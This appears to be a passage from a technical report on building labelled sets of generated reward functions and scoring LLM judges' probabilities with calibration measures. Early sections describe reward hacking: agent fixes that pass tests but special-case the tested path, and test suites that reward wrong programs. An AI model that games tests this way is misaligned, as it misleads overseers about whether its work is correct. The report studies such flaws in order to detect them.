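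Behaving differently from the reference also doesn't prove that a fix is wrong. With Sonnet 4, only 4 of the 49 tasks showed the difference on an input that the bug report described. When Rajan hid the reference fix from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix.

All this limits how far a labelled set can rely on official verifiers. If an official verifier is too lenient, a generated verifier that is rightly stricter will give different results and be wrongly labelled a "mismatch".

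### Labels from stronger tests

Another way to get labels is to compare a reward already in use with a more thorough one for the same task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* does this with MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ later added about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones may be a false positive, meaning a wrong program that would have earned a reward.

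Before any training, the study ran an audit that needed little compute, sampling 16 programs per problem from an untrained model. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the extra tests was the leakiness score. The study then trained two sets of copies of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward for one set and the extra tests for the other.

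The audit predicted well which problems had original tests that would reward bad programs. Across 216 problems, the rank correlation between the leakiness score and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 0.80, where 1 means an identical ordering. After adjusting for problem difficulty, it was 0.79. On problems that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The researcher fixed this analysis in a preregistration before collecting the data.

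About two thirds of the problems had a leakiness score of zero, but that can be weak evidence, because for hard problems the score could be based on very few programs. In one case only four samples passed the original tests, and finding no failures among four is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 60%.

The extra tests were also often wrong. An exploratory part of the study checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and confirmed a real bug in 47.57%. In many of the others, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow or accepted only one of several conventions. The share with confirmed bugs started at 68.84% and fell as the researcher wrote more rules for recognising such faults. It was 45.37% and 62.78% for two other small models.

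So a failed extra test is only about as good as a coin toss for deciding whether a particular program is wrong, but it is much better for deciding whether a reward is wrong. A test suite fails an acceptance test if it passes even one bad program, and 94.3% of the problems in this audit had at least one rewarded program with a confirmed bug.

Passing the extra tests isn't enough either. For 313 of 378 problems, the two sets share no tests, so a program can pass the 105 extra tests and fail the original three. A careful label would require passing both sets. Researchers who have no equivalent of MBPP+ can ask a language model to write more tests, but they should run each new test on the reference solution before using it. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block exploits failed on the reference fix.

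The leaky rewards did little measurable harm to the trained models. On problems kept out of training, models rewarded by the original tests finished 0.20 percentage points behind the others, and the study ruled out a gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Most of the wrong programs were ones the models already wrote before training, and their share showed no growth in a longer run of 800 steps with two other small models.

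Under a consequence test based on this result, the original MBPP tests would count as harmless, although many of them would count as mismatches under an acceptance test. The harmless label holds only for models of this size trained this briefly. A more capable model might search out the gaps in the tests, as the agents in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* did.

### What to record about the set

The base rate, the share of rewards in the set that are matches, comes first because calibration depends on it. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to 60% of the matches it sees and to 15% of the mismatches. In a set that is half matches, 80% of the rewards it rates at 0.8 are matches, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If only a fifth of the rewards are matches, the figure drops to 50%, although the judge is just as good at telling them apart:

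(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5

The base rate, meaning the share of generated rewards that match task intent, is easy to confuse with the share of test solutions that are valid. In VerifierBench, 31.4% of the solutions are valid, but that figure reflects how many cases of each type the researchers wrote, not how many generated verifiers are matches. In the GPT-6 Astra batch, between 55% and 61% of verifiers accepted every valid solution, depending on the setting. If a match must also reject every invalid solution, the base rate is lower than this, because some of those verifiers accepted invalid solutions too.

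A set should also show which flaws somebody planted and which arose naturally. Planted flaws are cheap. The 1,410 altered verifiers from VerifierBench's sixth check, for example, are nearly ready-made mismatches. But planted flaws are found only where somebody thought to put them. Abrich wrote his edits after reading the verifiers' code, and warns that they give no estimate of how common such errors are. (This concerns flaws in the reward. Artificial solutions are a perfectly good way to reveal a natural flaw, though they may miss some that a trained agent would find.)

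Natural flaws take more work to confirm than planted ones. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had gone into a coding agent's training data because they passed their tests. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the reference fix on an input that the bug report described. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, or 6.9% of the 873, and a second model agreed on 56. No person checked their judgements. One of the fixes judged wrong treated the exact path used in the test as a special case. If a set contains both planted and natural flaws, a judge's results on each should stay separate, since a judge that catches deleted checks may not notice a tool missing from a list.

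Rewards for the same task should count as one cluster, because if the model has misread the task, all 16 candidates in a round of Eureka's search may share the mistake. A standard approximation for the effective sample size divides the number of rewards by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rewards per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a task. With m = 16 and ρ = 0.5, 800 rewards from 50 tasks hold about as much information as 94 independent ones.

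The MBPP audit shows how large this effect can be. It found that 47.57% of 2,821 programs had real bugs. The uncertainty interval would be about 46% to 49% if the programs were independent, but clustering them by problem widened it to 36.4% to 60.5%. The choice of weights matters even more, because a few problems with faulty extra tests supplied a large part of the programs. When every problem counts equally, the average share of real bugs is 81%. Retraining with new random seeds adds little new information, since the same 13 problems were among the 20 largest sources of false positives in all five runs.

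Finally, some cases must be held out from training and tuning the judge. These should be split off by task, because a judge trained or tuned on fifteen labelled rewards for clearing a table has already learned a lot about the sixteenth. Zhang and colleagues divided their tasks this way, but they reported τ²-bench and SWE-bench results on the tasks they had used to design the system and kept the test tasks in reserve. They added Terminal-Bench after settling the design, so those results are better evidence of how the system handles new tasks.

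A model may also have seen a public benchmark's tasks and solutions during its original training, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. VerifierBench's cases are now public too, so any team that scores a future judge on them will need some private cases as well.

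## Getting a probability from a language model

To score a judge against a labelled set, researchers also need the judge's probability that each reward matches the task's intent. They can ask the model for a number, read the probabilities it calculates before it answers, compare answers across repeated runs or different models, or train a small predictor on the model's internal state.

With many prompts, the model gives a verdict and then its confidence in that verdict. If the verdict is "mismatch" and the confidence is 90%, the stated probability of a match is 10%.

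### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to give the judge the task, the reward code and a question, and ask for a probability. This takes one call and works with any model. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do.

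The confidence a model writes down is still somewhat informative. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, using chat models trained on human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each method was scored by expected calibration error (ECE), which summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 for written confidence and 0.140 for sampling, and GPT-4's was 0.024 and 0.078. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses, each with a probability, cut its ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065. Reasoning step by step before answering didn't help.

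Those models are now old, and written numbers look less precise in later measurements. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six newer models to answer general-knowledge and maths questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68.4% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were correct. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better for every model.

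For rewards, the shorter scale is too coarse near 1. With the losses used earlier (10 for a bad training run and 0.5 for asking a person), training is the best choice only when the probability of a match is above 0.95. On a scale from 0 to 20, 19 means 0.95 and 20 means 1, so only a score of 20, which means certainty, would pass that threshold. A scale from 0 to 100 also allows scores from 96 to 99. For only ranking candidates, 0 to 20 looks like the better choice.

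The surrounding instructions also affect calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that pick the better of two responses. Telling the judge to state any doubts in its reasoning improved the calibration of its written confidence for three of four models. A confidence scale of 0 to 100 also worked better than 0 to 1 for three of the four.

The choice of model probably matters more than any of this. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their written confidence with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (lower is better). Scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

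### Reading the token probabilities

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", researchers can read the probability of "yes" directly. They usually divide it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so 0.63 for "yes" and 0.27 for "no" gives 0.7. This takes one short call to the model and avoids the round numbers that models tend to write when asked to state a probability.

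The probability a model assigns to the word "yes" does not necessarily match how often "yes" is right. Tian and colleagues found that training on human feedback generally made the token probabilities of one Llama model less well calibrated.

Many judges also reason before they answer. This reasoning may fix the verdict before the judge states it, leaving a probability close to 0 or 1 even if the reasoning raised doubts. Radharapu and colleagues tested a confidence measure based on output-token probabilities with seven reasoning judges. For five of them, the probability that a correct verdict received higher confidence than a wrong one was between 44% and 51%, no better than chance.

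*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ratings. A judge rates an agent's attempt on a 20-level scale, and the score is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. On a set of computer tasks, the judge scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one in 77.5% of pairs, compared with 73.1% at the coarsest setting. This average is useful for ranking, but it isn't the probability of a match. A judge that puts nearly all its probability on 10 ("borderline") produces about the same average as one that splits it evenly between 1 and 20.

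Kwok and colleagues note that some models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, don't make their token probabilities available. To get around this, they had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. With one evaluation per pair, this raised accuracy from 74.9% to 80.1%. But the resulting number reflects how Gemini responds to GPT-5.5's analysis, so it would need its own calibration test.

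### Repeating the question

Researchers can also ask the judge the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability. This needs only the text of the answers, but ten runs use about ten times as much compute as one. Radharapu and colleagues got the best calibration from about ten runs and found that judges tended to become overconfident with more runs.

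Ten runs give only a coarse estimate of how often a judge answers "yes". A judge that answers "yes" 95% of the time will do so on all ten runs in about 60% of cases, compared with about 90% for a judge that answers "yes" 99% of the time. Ten "yes" answers therefore do little to show whether the judge's true rate is above the 0.95 threshold.

More importantly, the share measures how stable the verdict is. If a judge always takes "clear the table" to mean "leave nothing on the surface", it will approve Reward A ten times out of ten.

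Asking different models should expose some of these misreadings, and it takes one call per model. But models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The formula used earlier for rewards that share a task gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

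*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. As a rough illustration, suppose each judge is right 70% of the time and the odds of a match start out even. Ten independent votes for a match would raise its probability to about 99.98%, but 3.51 votes would raise it to only about 95%. Using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors.

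Disagreement between models is more informative than disagreement among one model's samples. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5% of answers where a model's own samples showed the least uncertainty, disagreement with other models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. If one judge approves a reward ten times out of ten and another rejects it, a person should probably review the reward.

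### Training a probe on the judge

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. The activations may contain information about the model's uncertainty that doesn't appear in its answer. A linear probe is a predictor that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

Radharapu and colleagues built their probe in four steps:

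1. They had a judge reason about two responses, voice any doubts and give a verdict.
2. They saved the activations for the last token from a layer near the middle of the model.
3. They labelled the verdict 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong.
4. They trained the probe on 4,000 such verdicts to minimise the Brier score, and limited its output to between 0 and 1.

Training the probe doesn't change the judge. Once the probe is trained, each probability takes one run of the judge and a trivial calculation. That is about a tenth of the compute needed to sample ten answers, and about the same as asking for a written number, which also takes one run.

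The table gives the ECE for one of the judges, Llama 70B. The probe's training data came from the same collection as the first test set, but not from the other two.

| Method | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Majority share of ten samples | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Linear probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe was much better calibrated on the first two sets and worse on RewardBench, where the judges were right more often. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe gives conservative estimates, while written confidence tends to be too high, and that overconfidence does little harm when most verdicts are correct. This resembles the base-rate problem described earlier, because a probe trained where a judge often fails can give probabilities that are too low where the judge usually succeeds.

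A well-calibrated probe may also be unable to tell which verdicts are wrong. On JudgeBench, the chance that the probe gave a correct verdict more confidence than a wrong one was between 52% and 71%, depending on the judge. For written confidence, the range was 47% to 69%. One judge was right on about 55% of the cases, so a probe that always gave 0.55 would have been well calibrated for that judge but useless for choosing which verdicts to trust.

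The Python problems in PPE Correctness are the closest of these tests to judging reward code. On them, six judges had an ECE of 0.13 to 0.30 for written confidence and 0.04 to 0.06 for the probe. But these judges were choosing the correct program from a pair and did not have to work out what an incomplete request meant.

A probe for generated rewards would need access to the judge's activations, which most commercial models don't provide. It would also need many labelled rewards. The 19 models tested on VerifierBench may have written about 4,200 verifiers in total, but for only 222 tasks. Anyone who retrains the judge may have to retrain the probe too.

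### Why similar proposals don't show a match

Some systems for generating rewards calculate an "uncertainty" that is easy to confuse with the probability of a mismatch. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, ask a language model for several reward functions and break each one into components, such as a bonus for speed or a penalty for falling. The uncertainty of a component is

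U = 1 − (number of proposals containing a near-identical component) / (number of proposals)

Two components count as near-identical if their text or meaning is more than 95% similar. Yang and colleagues assume that a model understands the task well if it keeps proposing the same component, and they describe such proposals as highly reliable.

Suppose a model writes ten rewards for clearing the table, and all ten repeat Reward A. The uncertainty is 1 − 10/10 = 0, the lowest possible value, but every one of them would give full points for sweeping everything onto the floor. The rewards agree because the model misread the request in the same way each time.

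If the tenth proposal instead gives points for objects in the bin, its component gets an uncertainty U of 0.9, while the flawed one gets 0.1. Treating 1 − U as the probability of a match would give the flawed reward 0.9 and the better one 0.1.

The system instead uses the score to remove duplicate proposals, so that it doesn't train on the same reward twice, and to find unusual ones to tune more, since they may contain a useful new idea. It would therefore tune the bin reward more, and training would test both rewards against the benchmark's own measure.

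*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) uses a related score, 1 minus the larger of a component's textual and semantic similarity. The language model rewrites components with high scores, and the system keeps the most consistent version. Here the language model would probably rewrite the unusual bin component, while the ten identical components would again score 0.

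Variation between proposed rewards can still be useful to a judge. If half of them reward putting a half-full cup in the bin and half reward leaving it on the table, the request probably has more than one reasonable reading.

### A question for Reward B

A judge's probability of 0.6 for Reward B could reflect a possible bug in the code or possible disagreement among people about whether the half-full cup belongs in the bin. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that standard uncertainty measures, even in combination, don't distinguish an ambiguous question from a gap in the model's knowledge. It is safer to ask the judge about the code and the request separately.

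The following prompt does this with an acceptance test. The task, the reward code and a description of the room would come first.

> Someone who has not seen this reward will choose 40 ways the room could look after an attempt, including unusual ones. The two people who set the task will separately mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable. The reward is a match if they agree on all 40 and it gives full points to exactly the ones they accept.
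>
> Describe the most likely ways the reward could fail this test, and mention any doubts. Then answer both questions with a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means impossible, 50 means a coin toss and 100 means certain.
>
> CODE: If the two people agree on all 40, how likely is it that the reward gives full points to exactly the ones they accept?
>
> REQUEST: How likely is it that the two people disagree about at least one?

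Because a disagreement rules out a match, the probability of a match is CODE × (1 − REQUEST), with both answers divided by 100. If the judge answers 80 for CODE and 25 for REQUEST on Reward B, the probability is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Another reward might get 60 and 0, which also gives 0.6. For Reward B, someone should ask the people who set the task about the cup, while for the other reward, someone should check the code.

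Researchers can score each answer against the actual outcome. Every reward has an outcome for REQUEST, but only rewards on which the two people agree have one for CODE. Nobody appears to have tested this wording. Asking for possible failures first resembles asking for several guesses, which helped in 2023, but it could also make the judge too pessimistic.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some answers will contain no usable number, and leaving them out of the score makes the judge look better than it is. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Nano gave no readable choice in 18.7% of cases. Across all models, most refusals came on questions about the exact words of well-known texts, often because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted material. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each missing answer with a random choice at 25% confidence, warning that dropping these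 cases would favour models that refuse mostly on difficult questions.

If a judge refuses to say whether a reward matches the task intent, researchers can score the refusal as a probability of 0.5, or as the base rate if they have estimated it from other labelled rewards. Suppose one judge answers 80 of 100 questions with a Brier score of 0.10 and refuses the 20 hardest. A second judge does equally well on the 80 and scores 0.22 on the hard ones. Dropping the refusals makes the first judge look better, with 0.10 against the second judge's overall 0.124. Counting each refusal as 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25, raises the first judge's score to 0.13, which is worse than the second's.

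Researchers should fix this rule and the number of retries before they see any results, and report how many answers were missing. In actual use, a refusal is a good reason to send the reward to a person.

The rules should also cover numbers with unclear units. One of the prompts that Radharapu and colleagues published specifies a confidence scale of 0 to 100 but uses 0.85 in its example answer. A reply of "1" to such a prompt could mean 1% or complete certainty. Treating that reply as unreadable is better than choosing the meaning that improves the score.

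## Scoring the probabilities

Once every reward in a labelled set has a probability, researchers can score the judge by comparing each probability with the outcome, which is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. They will have to do this themselves, because model developers rarely publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine had results on dozens of benchmarks, but none had calibration results.

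The calculations below use the same ten judgements throughout:

| Stated probability of a match | Rewards | Matches | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Half of the ten rewards match the task intent. The judge's probabilities are somewhat informative, since both rewards it rated 0.2 are mismatches. But only 60% of the rewards it rated 0.9 are matches, slightly less than the share among those it rated 0.6.

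### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns one probability and one outcome into a penalty, and the judge's score is the average of these penalties. Some papers reverse the sign, so that higher is better. Suppose rewards of a certain kind match task intent with probability p. The rule is proper if stating p gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if stating any other number gives a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such a rule encourages a forecaster to be careful and honest.

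Absolute error, the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, looks like a natural penalty but isn't proper. If the judge states x, the penalty is 1 − x for a match and x for a mismatch, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x

If a reward has probability p of matching the task's intent and the judge states x, the expected absolute error is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x. This is a straight line in x, so stating 1 minimizes the error when p is above 0.5, and stating 0 minimizes it when p is below 0.5. For a reward with a 60% chance of matching, stating 0.6 has an expected error of 0.48, while stating 1 has an expected error of 0.40. In the ten judgements, the average absolute error is 0.39, and rounding every answer to 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.30. Tuning a judge's prompt on absolute error could easily produce a judge that always states 0 or 1.

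The Brier score squares the distance instead. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a reward matches the task intent with probability p and the judge states probability x, the expected Brier score is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p), since both sides expand to x² − 2px + p. The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on x, and (x − p)² is 0 when x equals p and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that the judge gets the lowest expected score only by stating p.

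Of the ten judgements, the five at 0.9 contribute 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65. The three at 0.6 contribute 2 × 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.68, and the two at 0.2 contribute 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The total is 2.41, so the Brier score is 0.241. Rounding the answers to 0 or 1 would now worsen the score to 0.30.

Published Brier scores don't all use the same scale. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) follows Brier's original definition, which sums the squared errors for both outcomes and would give 0.482 here. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) also warns that the sum and the mean over outcomes differ by a factor equal to the number of outcomes.

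The log score gives a penalty of −ln x for a match and −ln(1 − x) for a mismatch, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected penalty is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and its slope is

−p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x)

The slope is negative when x is below p, zero at p and positive above it, so this rule is strictly proper too. The ten judgements have a log score of 0.731.

The Brier and log rules differ mainly in how they treat a confident mistake. If the judge gives a mismatched reward a 0.9, 0.99 or 1 probability of matching the intent, the Brier penalty is 0.81, 0.98 or 1, and the log penalty is 2.30, 4.61 or infinity. One wrong answer at 100% makes the average log penalty infinite, however good the other answers are. Language models make such mistakes easily, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's tests.

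Researchers can avoid infinite scores by keeping the probabilities between, for example, 0.005 and 0.995. That range makes sense for a judge that answers in whole percentages, because an answer of 100% could mean anything from 99.5% upwards. But the limit also sets the largest possible penalty (5.30 here), so researchers should choose it before seeing the results.

### Calibration and resolution

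A mediocre Brier score can come from poorly calibrated probabilities or from failing to tell good rewards from bad ones. Bröcker (2009) separates these causes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* by showing that the expected value of any strictly proper score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

Splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty starts with grouping the rewards by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its rewards that match, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, so it is high when the shares differ widely between groups. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and it is the same for every judge tested on the same set of rewards.

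- Reliability: 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.067² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.054
- Resolution: 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.167² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.063
- Uncertainty: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Together these give 0.054 − 0.063 + 0.25 = 0.241, as before. Most of the reliability penalty (0.045) comes from the overconfident answers at 0.9, and most of the resolution (0.05) comes from the two rewards at 0.2.

Recalibration can reduce the reliability term by mapping the judge's probabilities to values closer to the observed match rates. Removing that term completely would lower the Brier score to 0.187. Low resolution is harder to fix because the judge gives similar probabilities to rewards that match the task intent and rewards that don't. Improving resolution probably requires a better judge or more information about the task.

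The three terms add up exactly here because every reward in a group has the same stated probability. If a group covers a range, such as 0.8 to 1, a small remainder appears. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, avoid choosing ranges. Their method assumes that the share of matches should never fall as the stated probability rises, and merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. It would merge the rewards at 0.9 and 0.6, of which 5 out of 8 match. Reliability and resolution would then be 0.0535 and 0.0625, almost the same as before.

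### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) uses the same gaps as the reliability term but doesn't square them:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.21

The judge's probabilities are off by 21 percentage points on average. ECE is probably popular partly because figures like this are easy to understand.

But suppose a second judge gives every reward 0.5 without reading the code. Half of the rewards match, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.25, slightly worse than the first judge's 0.241, because its resolution is also 0. Anyone who chose between the judges by ECE instead of Brier score would pick the second, which provides no information about any reward.

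Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the trick works for any judge that always states the base rate, as do Ferrer and Ramos (2024) in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should not be used to judge how good a set of probabilities is, only to find out during development whether a system needs recalibrating. They also show that the absolute gap in ECE doesn't correspond to any proper scoring rule.

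ECE and the Brier score can disagree in real tests. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a LLaMA-3 model had a worse ECE in Chinese than in any other language, but its Brier score there was nearly the best outside English. The paper advises against interpreting calibration measures when a model is no more accurate than chance.

### Choosing the bins

Most judges state many different probabilities, so few rewards get exactly the same one. Researchers therefore sort the probabilities into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average probability with the share of its rewards that match the task's intent, though the result depends on the choice of bins.

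With one bin below 0.5 and one above it, the rewards at 0.9 and 0.6 share a bin. Their average probability is 0.79, and 62.5% of them match the task intent. The ECE drops from 0.21 to 0.17 even though the judge hasn't improved, because its probabilities were too high at 0.9 and slightly too low at 0.6, and the wider bin lets these errors partly cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies this cancellation as one of two sources of error in binned ECE, along with the randomness of the sample.

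Because language models favour a few round numbers, a small change in the bins can move many answers into a different bin at once. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that switching from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE for GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions by up to about 13% of its value. Comparisons between systems may still give the same result when the bins change. *Beyond the Final Layer* found that the languages other than English were clearly less well calibrated than English with both 5 and 25 bins.

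*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which avoids an arbitrary choice of bin count by adding bins as long as the share of correct answers rises from each bin to the next. For the ten judgements, it would stop at two equal-width bins, because three bins would separate the rewards at 0.9 from those at 0.6, and the share would no longer rise with each bin.

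Many studies measure confidence in the verdict instead of the probability of a match, which can change the ECE even more. When the judge gives a reward a 0.2 probability of matching, its verdict is "mismatch" with a confidence of 0.8. A bin from 0.8 to 1 would then combine five approvals at 0.9, of which three are right, with two rejections at 0.8, both right. The judge is overconfident when it approves rewards and underconfident when it rejects them, so these errors also partly cancel, and the ECE falls to 0.13. False approvals usually do more harm than false rejections, so it is better to measure the probability of a match.

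ECE is also biased upward on small samples. Even if a judge's probabilities are exactly right, the share of matches in a bin will differ from them by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error. A perfectly calibrated judge that stated 0.9 five times, 0.6 three times and 0.2 twice would have an average ECE of about 0.18 and would score 0.21 or worse about 37% of the time. An ECE of 0.21 on ten rewards is therefore hardly evidence of poor calibration. With 1,000 rewards in the same proportions, the average would be below 0.02.

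Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, show that the bias in estimated ECE changes fastest with sample size when the judge is already well calibrated. On a small test set, the bias can therefore differ before and after recalibration. In their experiments, the usual estimates could greatly overstate or understate how much recalibration had helped.

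Using separate data helps. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction to the judge's probabilities on one part of the data and measures how much it helps on the rest. Noise in the correction can then only lower the estimate. Ferrer and Ramos propose a similar measure, calibration loss, which is how far a correction, preferably fitted on separate data, reduces a proper score. But no method solves the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that a squared version of ECE cannot be estimated consistently without some assumptions.

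### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the gaps instead of averaging them. The horizontal axis gives the stated probability, the vertical axis gives the share of matches, and a perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. The ten judgements give three points, with the one at 0.9 far below the diagonal, the one at 0.6 just above it, and the one at 0.2 at the bottom of the plot. The point at 0.9 shows that the judge is overconfident when it approves a reward, which the average gap of 0.21 can't show.

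Checking stated probabilities against outcomes is older than machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so the forecaster slightly underestimated the chance of rain in that range.

Each point in a reliability diagram should be at the average probability in its bin, because the bin's midpoint can be misleading. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0 to four cases, one of which is positive, and a probability of 1 to four others, three of which are positive. With two bins, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75, which match the shares of positive cases. Using the midpoints would make the model look perfectly calibrated, although its probabilities are off by 25 percentage points in both bins.

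The diagram should also show how many rewards lie behind each point, with error bars. With only two rewards at 0.2, the error bar on that point would cover much of the chart. Lane (2025) describes 82 calibration metrics in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* and recommends line plots over bar charts for the diagram.

### When proper scores disagree

The Brier score put the informative judge ahead of the constant one. The log score reverses the order:

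| Measure | Informative judge | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.241 | 0.25 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.731 | 0.693 |

The informative judge scores worse than the constant judge on the log score because of its two false approvals at 0.9. These account for 4.61 of its total penalty of 7.31, while the constant judge's total is 6.93. The informative judge loses 1.46 to the constant judge on the five rewards at 0.9 and gains back only 1.08 on the other five. On the Brier score, it loses 0.40 on the rewards at 0.9 and gains 0.49 on the rest, so it finishes 0.09 ahead. In Bröcker's split of the log score, the reliability penalty is 0.203 and the resolution is 0.166, so the judge's poor calibration outweighs its ability to tell good rewards from bad ones.

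Both rules are strictly proper, so neither is wrong. A strictly proper rule gives the true probabilities the best expected score, but that doesn't determine how to rank two imperfect judges. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives an example in which strictly proper rules disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, and one rule rates them as equal. Bröcker also considers it plausible that such rankings depend on the rule, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) concludes that scoring rules provide no universally acceptable ranking.

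The Brier score and the log score can rank real forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four organisations' daily forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency has a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but a worse log score, infinity against 0.587. The infinite score means that the agency gave a probability of 0 or 1 at least once and was wrong.

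Dimitriadis and colleagues also explain the disagreement. Suppose people train only on rewards above a certain probability. The right cut-off depends on how harmful a false approval is compared with a false rejection. Any proper score is a weighted average of the losses at all possible cut-offs. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally, while the log score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1.

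Which judge is better on the ten judgements depends on the cut-off. If the loss is 2 for a false rejection and 1 for a false approval, the cut-off is one third. People using the informative judge would train on eight rewards, including three mismatches, and lose 3. With the constant judge, they would train on all ten and lose 5. If the loss is instead 1 for a false rejection and 3 for a false approval, the cut-off is 0.75. People using the informative judge would train on the five rewards at 0.9 and lose 8 in total, 6 from two mismatches they trained on and 2 from two matches they discarded. With the constant judge, they would discard all ten rewards and lose 5.

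The informative judge is better for any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.6, and the constant judge is better between 0.6 and 0.9. Below 0.2 and above 0.9, both lead to the same decisions. If one judge had been at least as good at every cut-off, no proper score would have ranked it lower. Since neither is, the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is to the people using the judge.

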